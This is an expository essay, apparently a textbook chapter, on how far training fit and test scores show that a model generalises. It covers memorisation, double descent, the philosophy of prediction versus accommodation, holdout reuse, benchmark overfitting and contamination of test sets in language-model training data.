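The theorem does not show that all learners are equally good in practice. Weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that the labels we have seen carry no information about the rest, and nearly all the labellings in that average look random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity (2023)* argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* makes a similar objection but admits that it is circular, because we expect the world to be regular on the grounds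 that it has been regular so far, which is itself an inductive inference. Few people will worry about this circularity in practice. The theorem does establish that a perfect fit supports a prediction only together with some assumption about where the data come from.

This is consistent with the guarantee for small classes of rules, which holds for every source. The guarantee limits how often a bad rule will fit, but it does not give the probability that a rule that fits is bad. When labels are set by coin toss, some cut-off fits the seven visible points in 14 cases out of 128, or 11% of the time. In those cases, that cut-off still gets only about half of the hidden points right.

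### Memorising and generalising together

A model that fits its training data perfectly may also predict well on new inputs. Any rule that predicts well can be combined with a lookup table that overrides it on the exact training inputs. The combination has zero training loss, and if new inputs almost never repeat old ones, it predicts as well as the rule alone. So a perfect fit neither shows that a model has learned something general nor rules it out.

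In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that as the capacity of models grows, test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks around the point where the models can only just fit the training data exactly, and the second fall sometimes takes it below its earlier minimum. The textbook account, which statisticians long accepted, includes only the first fall and the rise, as seen with polynomials of increasing degree. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that for several of the methods involved, a better measure of capacity turns the curve back into the textbook one, though Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the objection does not cover deep neural networks.

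A common explanation is that a model at the peak has very few ways to fit the data, just as only one cubic passes through four points, whereas a larger model has many and training may favour a smooth one. For linear models with more coefficients than examples, Zhang and colleagues show that the usual training procedure, started from zero, finds the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. But smaller coefficients did not reliably predict better performance. On a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% while the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that researchers call such preferences "simplicity" and cite the older theory in support, although no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with generalisation. This criticism of the explanation seems fair, but it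 doesn't affect the observation that large models can fit the training data perfectly and still predict well.

Feldman (2019) goes further in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* and argues that a learner may have to memorise to predict as well as possible. Photographs of birds, for instance, vary in species, angle and background, and a few kinds of picture are common while a great many are rare. A training set of $n$ examples will contain only one example of some kinds. If such a kind makes up roughly one in $n$ of all pictures, storing its label will probably help with later pictures of that kind. If it is much rarer, storing the label is useless. The learner can't tell from one example how rare its kind is, so it does best to store the labels of all such examples.

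Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of example, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

His definition of memorisation compares two training runs. For a learner $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example,

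$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. A label counts as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. On average over training sets, this quantity equals the generalisation gap. For the small Inception network it would be roughly 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones, so even the successful network seems to have memorised a good many labels.

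Feldman's practical evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any one example. On a set of photographed house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model trained normally. These methods also disturb training in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail (2025)*, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition (2025)* argues that memorised rare cases can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

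### How much a language model can store

A lookup table needs room for its entries, so one way to judge a fit is to compare the size of the training data with how much the model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity in small language models. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model works with), with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. These sequences have no pattern to learn, and each carries 704 bits of information, or 11 per token. The researchers calculated how much a trained model had stored from the number of bits it saved when they used it to compress the sequences.

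As the training set grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower limit on what the model can store, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok? (2026)* found about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels.

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. The model therefore cannot predict its training text well by storing all of it, although it can still store some passages. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying it here is an extrapolation, but the shortage of storage is so great that even a large error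 would not change the conclusion.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity. Their loss on new text peaked around the point where the training data just filled that capacity, as in double descent, and began to fall only with larger training sets. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to use what the examples have in common.

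The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very small sets always did. Models trained on large, deduplicated sets still completed some training sequences, but they completed unseen sequences at almost the same rate. A model can therefore reproduce a training text without having memorised it, because some texts are predictable.

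### Rules and facts

Many tasks require a model to both learn a rule and memorize exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense by a rule, but "went" has to be memorized. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a mathematical version of this problem in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. For most training examples, the label is +1 or −1 according to the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, which is the rule. For a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the label is instead chosen at random with equal probability, and these are the facts. The learner isn't told which examples are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and return the recorded label for every fact.

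A linear model, which itself outputs the sign of a weighted sum, can't do both well. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the rule. Farné and colleagues compare it with kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input. In their analysis, the similarity behaves like

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

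where $\rho$ is 1 if the two inputs are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With $d = 10{,}000$, two unrelated inputs typically have a $\rho$ of about 0.01 in size, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The squared term thus almost vanishes except when an input meets itself, and it works much like a lookup table attached to the model. The other term can carry the rule.

The result depends on the balance between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$. Farné and colleagues prove that with squared-error loss, some balance lets the model recall every fact and also apply the rule as well as any of these kernel methods can. In an example with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. With the hinge loss, another common loss, the two goals conflict slightly, and a model tuned for the lowest error on new inputs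 loses some recall.

These methods fall further behind the best possible learner as the data grow. To halve an already small error, a kernel method with squared loss needs about four times as much data, whereas the best possible learner needs only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match that faster rate and still recall the facts.

They also tested trained networks on 6,144 CIFAR10 images of cats, dogs and cars. The cats and dogs had correct labels, but the 1,228 cars had random ones. The researchers trained a four-layer network, froze its representation and refitted only the final step, using penalties of different strengths. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its random training label. A network with a random, untrained representation did not reproduce a substantial share of the cars' labels at its own best penalty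 strength. But cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the trained network may have separated the exceptions by their appearance. It could not have done so if some of the cats had the random labels instead.

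## Why should correct predictions of new cases count for more than fit to known ones?

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, philosophers argued about the "method of hypothesis", which let scientists accept a claim about things nobody could observe if it accounted for what people did observe. Critics pointed out that anyone could adjust such a claim until it fitted the observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Herschel and William Whewell replied that some hypotheses also predict things that nobody has yet seen. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, so it had to be true. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight.

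In today's terms, a theory accommodates an observation if its author designed it to fit that observation, and predicts the observation if the theory fits without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that an observation supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. If the data then agree, the hypothesis has two kinds of support, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only one. Keynes thought this other reason was the only advantage of prediction, so a mere guess gained nothing from being made before the data were seen.

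Karl Popper wanted to separate science from theories such as Freud's psychoanalysis, whose supporters, he thought, could adjust their explanations to suit any event. He counted a confirmation only if it came from a risky prediction, one where without the theory we would have expected a result that contradicts it. But Popper believed that no evidence can make a theory even probable. His view explains why theories should make risky predictions, but it gives no reason to expect a theory that has predicted well so far to get the next case right, and anyone who relies on a test score needs such a reason.

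### From unknown facts to unused facts

Popper counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This makes the strength of the evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun slowly shifts, and that Newton's mechanics did not fully explain the shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right value. If he did not use that value to build the theory, it is hard to see why it should matter that astronomers already knew it.

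In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory's author set out to solve. Later writers mostly settled on a simpler condition, called use-novelty, under which a fact is novel if the author did not use it to build the theory. Mayo (2014) distinguishes this from two other senses of novelty, one in which nobody knew the fact and another in which no rival theory predicted it. She says use-novelty best captures the intuition against counting evidence twice, once to construct a hypothesis and again to support it.

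Critics complained that use-novelty makes the standing of a theory depend on what its author was thinking. John Worrall avoids this by asking whether anyone needed a fact to settle a part of the theory that was still open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not by itself give the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can work it out from the light and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. The bands support that wavelength for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but they give no reason to accept the theory. If the physicist then uses the wavelength to correctly predict the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory too.

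An example from Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, shows the logic in numbers. Two theories say how a quantity $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$, without noise:

$$z = ax + by + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad z = dx + ey^2 + f.$$

Each theory has three unknown constants, so three observations are enough to fix them. If $z$ is 6 at (1, 2), 8 at (2, 3) and 12 at (2, 4), the first theory becomes $z = -2x + 4y$ and the second becomes $z = -\tfrac{6}{7}x + \tfrac{4}{7}y^2 + \tfrac{32}{7}$. Both fit these observations perfectly, and would have fit any other three values of $z$ at the same points. At (3, 4), the first predicts 10 and the second about 11.14. The fourth observation is 10, which rules out the second theory.

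Colin Howson defended Keynes by arguing that ordinary probability already accounts for such differences. Suppose that two theories are initially equally probable, but one leaves a constant open among ten equally likely values, while the other specifies it. An experiment gives the result that the second theory predicted, and the first theory can match it with only one of its ten values. The version of the first theory with that value had a tenth of the second theory's probability before the experiment, and it still has a tenth afterwards. This comparison doesn't depend on who proposed what, or when. The argument answers the claim that prediction has some value of its own, but it only helps people who can list the alternatives and say how probable each one is.

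### An urn and a coin

Some philosophers went further than Worrall and held that a theory gets no support at all from data its author used. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson's counterexample is an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, and does this 1,000 times. Suppose 300 of the draws are black. The person then proposes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets in the urn are black.

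This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet the data support it well. Whatever the true proportion is, the share of black tickets in 1,000 draws will be within three percentage points of it about 94% of the time or more. Statisticians reason this way whenever they report a margin of error. The reasoning requires the background assumption that every draw has the same chance of being black and does not affect the others.

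The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example that Mayo used to find the flaw in Giere's argument. If a teacher calculates the average of her pupils' test scores, the result is certain to fit the scores, whatever they are. But it is not certain to fit the true average, whatever that is, because a different true average would have led her to a different answer. A method should be judged by whether it would probably have exposed a false hypothesis, and some uses of data fail this test. One study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance, for the same reason that a model able to produce many labellings can easily fit coin tosses.

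Data can support a hypothesis that someone built from them, but Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment suggests that successful prediction can support it more. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which show no apparent pattern, writes down the results and adds "heads" for the 100th. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people have the same list and the same 99 results, but nearly everyone would bet on the second person's 100th entry and not on the first's.

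Maher's explanation is that the second person seems to have a reliable method. Let the initial probability that someone can foresee coin tosses be one in a billion billion, or $10^{-18}$. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability $(1/2)^{99}$, which is about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$. After the 99 successes, the odds in favour of a reliable method are therefore roughly

$$\frac{10^{-18}}{1.6 \times 10^{-30}} \approx 6 \times 10^{11},$$

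or 600 billion to one. The first person would have matched the 99 results with or without a reliable method, so the match leaves the tiny initial probability where it was. In effect, this person has made a lookup table with a guess added at the end.

The calculation assumes that a method is either perfect or no better than guessing, though Maher later showed that the argument also works for degrees of reliability. The calculation also assumes some initial chance that the person has a reliable method. If we knew that the second list had come from shuffling cards, we would have to attribute the 99 successes to luck.

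Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. If both people continue the pattern, we trust them about equally. Lange concludes that the difference in the original case does not come from prediction as such. A patternless list looks like a set of unrelated claims, so confirming some of them gives us no reason to believe the rest. Successful prediction suggests that something we haven't noticed connects the claims. In the alternating case we can already see the connection, so we don't need the evidence from prediction.

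Lange's and Maher's accounts are both forms of weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, but they disagree about what it is a sign of. Douglas and Magnus (2013) argue in *State of the field* that a correct prediction can be a sign of different things in different cases, and that its value often comes from gaps in scientists' knowledge. They concede that a prediction has less value for someone who knows all the evidence and fully understands the theory, but scientists are never in that position.

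### Guarding against overfitting

A successful prediction can indicate that a theory has not been fitted to noise. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is a defective method only when it does not guard against this overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor formed her theory from the first part of the data and then predicted the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator had all the data before she proposed a theory. If Penny had fitted the noise in the first part, she would probably have predicted the second part badly, so her success is evidence that she avoided overfitting. Annie's good fit does not provide this evidence.

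Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory when we don't know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them. If both scientists arrived at the same theory, it will do equally well in future whoever proposed it. If the theories differ but we can measure how well each balances fit against flexibility, we can compare them directly, and their history adds no further evidence.

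The measure that Hitchcock and Sober have in mind is the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's. It estimates how well a model will predict new data, using only the data that fitted it:

$$\text{score} = \ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term, the log-likelihood, is higher the more probable the fitted model makes the data. The second corrects for the fact that the parameters have adapted to this particular sample.

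We can see why the correction has this size when a model predicts by a weighted sum, the noise has a variance of 1 and training minimises the squared error. Each parameter then fits, on average, one unit of squared noise, which lowers the total squared error on the training data by 1. Fitting this noise also raises the total error on fresh answers to the same inputs by 1, because the noise will not recur. The difference is 2 for each parameter. For Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is minus half the total squared error, plus a constant, so the difference in log-likelihood is 1 per parameter. For the average squared error, the correction adds $2k/n$ to the training loss of a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ training examples.

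The line and the cubic from the first section, with their four training points, give the following results.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Training loss | Training loss + 2k/n | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Line | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| y = 2x, proposed in advance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected figure ranks the models in the right order without any new data. It is too high for the line, which happened to absorb only 0.8 units of noise instead of the average of 2. The correction is right on average over many samples but can be wrong for any one.

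The last row has no adjustable parameters only if somebody proposed $y = 2x$ without looking at the four points. If they chose the slope to fit the points, it counts as one adjustable parameter. Steele and Werndl therefore interpret the correction as a penalty for having already used the data. They conclude that scientists may use the same data both to fit a model and to assess it, if they correct for the double use. This seems a better rule than banning double use, which would discard the support that the draws give to the hypothesis about the urn.

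Steele and Werndl compare two models of six observations, one with two explanatory variables and the other with only the first of them. The larger model fits slightly better, with a mean squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. But in leave-one-out cross-validation, its average error on the omitted point is 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the smaller model. The smaller model also scores better under Akaike's method with an extra term for small samples. The two methods agree because their estimates become approximately equal as the number of observations grows.

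Both methods assume that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. Akaike's also requires technical conditions under which the number of parameters is a fair measure of flexibility. That measure fails for the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ from the previous section, which have one parameter but infinite capacity.

Akaike's correction, which subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood, can also penalize a model too heavily. Zhang and colleagues' image networks had more than a million parameters and were trained on 50,000 images. A log-likelihood for class labels can't exceed 0, so such a network would score below −1,000,000 after the correction. A program that always gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth has no adjustable parameters and would score about −115,000. Akaike's formula would therefore rank guessing above a network that classified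 86% of new images correctly. Akaike's result doesn't apply to models with far more parameters than examples, so developers of large networks can't replace new data with a simple count of parameters.

### An advantage of accommodation

All of this assumes that the data are accurate. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are more likely to be accurate than predicted data, other things being equal. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to invent results that agree with it, or to leave out results that don't, perhaps without realising it. A scientist who has no hypothesis yet can't bias the data towards one, and can later get a good fit honestly by changing the hypothesis.

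To connect this with the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule for uncertain evidence by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $D$ the reported data, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } D).$$

Suppose a hypothesis $H$ has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If we are 99% sure that accommodated data are accurate, the probability of $H$ is 0.795. If we are only 95% sure that predicted data are accurate, it is 0.775. The effect is small in this invented case, but it grows with our doubts about the data and with how much their accuracy changes the probability of $H$.

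Dellsén's historical example is Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded in 1936 that someone, whom he suspected to be an assistant, had falsified the data from most of Mendel's experiments to match Mendel's expectations. Dellsén also cites an analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

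He does not claim that accommodation is better overall. Predicted data can still show that a theory came from a reliable method, and in most cases both prediction and accommodation have advantages, with no general way to tell which is greater. For scientists who gathered the data themselves, the advantage of accommodation practically disappears. The argument also seems weaker when a scientist is committed to a broad theory and only its details are open, because the scientist then has a motive to prefer data that the theory can accommodate.

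### Old data as new evidence

If novelty depends on use, the 10,000 test images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment count as new as long as training left them out, even though they existed before the networks did. Steele and Werndl say explicitly that the data used to test a prediction in cross-validation must be new in this sense. They quote the statistician Mervyn Stone, who in 1974 described a cautious colleague setting aside a random part of a sample without looking at it. The colleague can then analyse the rest freely, confident that the set-aside data "will deliver an unbiased judgment".

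Applying Maher's reasoning about coin tosses to a test set is an inference, but the two situations are very similar. The small Inception network classified about 8,570 of the test images correctly. A program that guessed at random among the ten classes would average 1,000, and its score would rarely differ from that by more than about 100. The network's score is therefore overwhelming evidence that training produced something that works on further images from the same source. Its perfect training score is not evidence of this, because the network also scored perfectly when it was trained on random labels.

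Keynes's alternative doesn't help much with neural networks. A physicist may have independent reasons to expect a certain law, but nobody has an independent reason to favour one particular setting of a million parameters. We also can't read through the parameters to see whether they add up to a rule, as Lange's observer does with the alternating tosses. A neural network is like the theory of a scientist whose reasoning we can't inspect, which is the case where Hitchcock and Sober think successful prediction is informative.

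In cross-validation, correct predictions of held-out data also support the method of fitting models, not just one fitted model. As Steele and Werndl describe it, the statistician finishes by fitting a model to all the data. No new data then remain to test that model, but the earlier results still estimate how well models fitted this way predict. If the statistician held out a large share of the data, the estimate applies to models fitted to less data than the final one.

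A test set can also have the advantage that Dellsén finds in accommodation. If other people collected it before the model existed, they could not have shaped it to make that model look good. A test set that the developer assembles afterwards lacks this protection, even though its examples are newer.

Both advantages depend on the developer's honesty about what went into training. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then claims to predict it. A developer who trains on the test questions and reports the score as a test result does much the same thing. We may not be able to tell this from the correct answers, so to interpret the score, we have to know whether the developer used the questions to train the model or to choose repeatedly between models.

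## How much does a test-set score establish, and when does a test stop being new?

The small Inception network from the last two sections classified 85.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this figure is likely to be from the network's true accuracy on images from the same source. Let $\hat a$ be the accuracy measured on $n$ test items and $a$ the true accuracy. For any margin $t$,

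$$\Pr(|\hat a - a| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $t$ is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, which puts the network's true accuracy between 84.3% and 87.1%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or anything else about how the network works. The margin is slightly wider than necessary for answers that are either right or wrong, because the inequality covers every kind of score between 0 and 1. For right-or-wrong answers, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a 95% margin of at most 1 percentage point with 10,000 items.

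If we test $m$ models, the chance that at least one score misses by $t$ or more is at most $m$ times as large, so the 0.05 in the formula becomes $0.05/m$. The table gives the resulting margins in percentage points.

| Test items | One model | 1,000 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Testing more models widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of their number. With 10,000 items, it would be only 3.0 points even for a million models. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many items.

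These figures hold only if the test items are independent draws from the same source as the cases we care about, and nobody used the test answers to build or choose the model. A developer can still pick the best of 1,000 models by test score and quote the wider margin, but only if all 1,000 existed before anyone saw a score.

### What reuse can do

Developers rarely keep their models independent of the test answers. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on a fixed test set, and decide what to change. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the test data, and later scores on the same data may rise while accuracy on new inputs stays the same.

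Using a test's scores to build a new model can raise that model's score on the test well above its true accuracy, as an invented example shows. A test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin tosses, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A competitor submits 1,000 models that answer at random. By luck, each scores slightly above or below 50%, and the best probably gets about 51.6%, which is within the margin of 2.3 points. The competitor then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each model is now right on slightly more than half of this test's questions, and the vote scores about 60%. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time.

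Hoeffding's inequality still holds here, but we have to count every model the final vote could have been. The vote depends on 1,000 verdicts of "above" or "below", so there are $2^{1000}$ possible models. The margin for that many models is 18.7 points, and a false gain of 10 points is well within it.

The reusable holdout, which Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and four other researchers, limits what an analyst can learn about individual test examples. The analyst never sees the test set directly. An algorithm answers questions about it, usually adding random noise, so that replacing any one example would barely affect the answers. This property, called differential privacy, still holds when the analyst uses each answer to choose the next question, though it gradually weakens. According to Hardt, the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of test examples.

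*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) tests such an algorithm, called Thresholdout, on simulated data whose labels are unrelated to the inputs. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary test set to choose variables overfitted to it, whereas Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. In a second simulation, some variables did predict the labels, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

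### Less damage than expected

Most developers keep reusing ordinary test sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harm this does on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part without telling competitors which examples are in which. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only when it ends. If they adapt their models to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Kaggle normally splits the test set at random, so a difference in difficulty between the parts can't explain a large gap.

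The researchers examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of them the score was plain accuracy, and in all but one of these the public and private scores followed each other closely. In the exception, the split between public and private data was not properly random. Four others had larger average gaps between the two scores than the rest, but three of them had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 examples, and the fourth used recordings from only seven people.

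The most popular of these competitions received 35,247 submissions, and its public part had 249,344 examples. On a yes-or-no task of that size, the voting trick could have raised a score from 50% to about 62%. Nothing like this happened, presumably because competitors were trying to improve their predictions rather than extract the answers. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps in the four most popular competitions were at most about a point.

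Roelofs and colleagues found more small gaps than chance would produce, and these gaps were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts. So some adaptation probably took place, with little effect on the results. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR10 and ImageNet, two image tests that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same sources of photographs and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. They then ran models from a decade of research on the new test sets. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

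| Test | Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

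Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error of a point or so is too small to explain these drops. Either developers had adapted their models to the original test images, or the new images were harder.

Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones on the new tests. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Adaptation should have produced the opposite pattern, because the developers of later models had more years of test scores to learn from.

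Recht and colleagues show how harder images could produce this pattern. In a simple version of their model, each classifier has a skill $s$, each test has a difficulty $d$, and accuracy is $\Phi(s-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. For the best CIFAR10 network, $s-d$ would have to be 2.14 on the original test and 1.70 on the new one. For random features, the values are 1.06 and 0.62. A single increase in difficulty of just under 0.45 therefore accounts for both the network's drop of 2.9 points and the random features' drop of 12.5. The researchers don't claim that this explanation is true, and they admit that adaptation could have lowered every model's performance by roughly the same amount.

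They also showed that a test's difficulty can depend on how its photographs are selected. To build the ImageNet test, they had asked workers to pick out the photographs in a grid that belonged to a given class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the photographs workers picked most often, and 11.8 points lower when they tried to match how often workers picked the original photographs. Both sets came from the same website and had correct labels. A test score can thus be accurate to within a point for its own source but more than ten points off for a source that looks the same. The new images may be harder only for models, since people did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR10 images.

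### Why benchmarks worked

A benchmark is a shared test on which developers compete. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they put them on the internet for everyone to use.

Hardt argues that this worked because the order of the models is much more stable than their scores. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but differing from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over between datasets in this way, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

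Recht and colleagues mention two possible reasons why reuse didn't spoil the rankings. Avrim Blum and Hardt had shown that a competition's scores can stay reliable after many submissions if it limits what competitors learn from each score, and researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to. Alternatively, the tested models may be much alike, because developers train them by similar methods on the same data. Either would keep the number of models that could have resulted far below the $2^{1000}$ in the coin-toss example. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

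Hardt thinks this arrangement works less well for language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of web text, so outsiders don't know how much of the training data resembled a given test. A worse model can score higher because its developer trained it on more questions like those in the test.

Benchmarks for language models also combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order of the models less stable. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model that comes last on the three tasks A wins and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B leads, although neither model's results have changed.

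Grading also becomes harder when models are better than the people who grade them. Researchers can use other models as judges, but these judges are biased in their own favour. A sample of answers graded by people can help correct the bias. But if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed for the same precision.

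### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It removes the use-novelty that made the questions evidence. Developers often filter out training texts that share long strings of words with well-known tests, but these filters can miss a translation or discussion of a test question.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it contains the test questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that these questions were available to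 anyone collecting web text, but not that a particular model learned them.

They also reworded 100 questions, replacing key names with indirect descriptions. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the sample is small and the new wording may be harder to understand. GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, did not get worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original wording, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the procedure.

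Reddy and Karmakar also hid part of a question and asked the models to restore it. On average, the models reproduced a hidden wrong answer option word for word 14.2% of the time and a hidden word in the question 47.4% of the time. When they combine such signs, including partial matches, Reddy and Karmakar count 72.5% of the questions as memorised. That figure is probably much too high. Missing words are often predictable, so comparing the models with random guessing from the whole vocabulary overstates the evidence for memorisation. The exact wording of a wrong option is harder to guess, so reproducing it is better evidence that a model has memorised the question.

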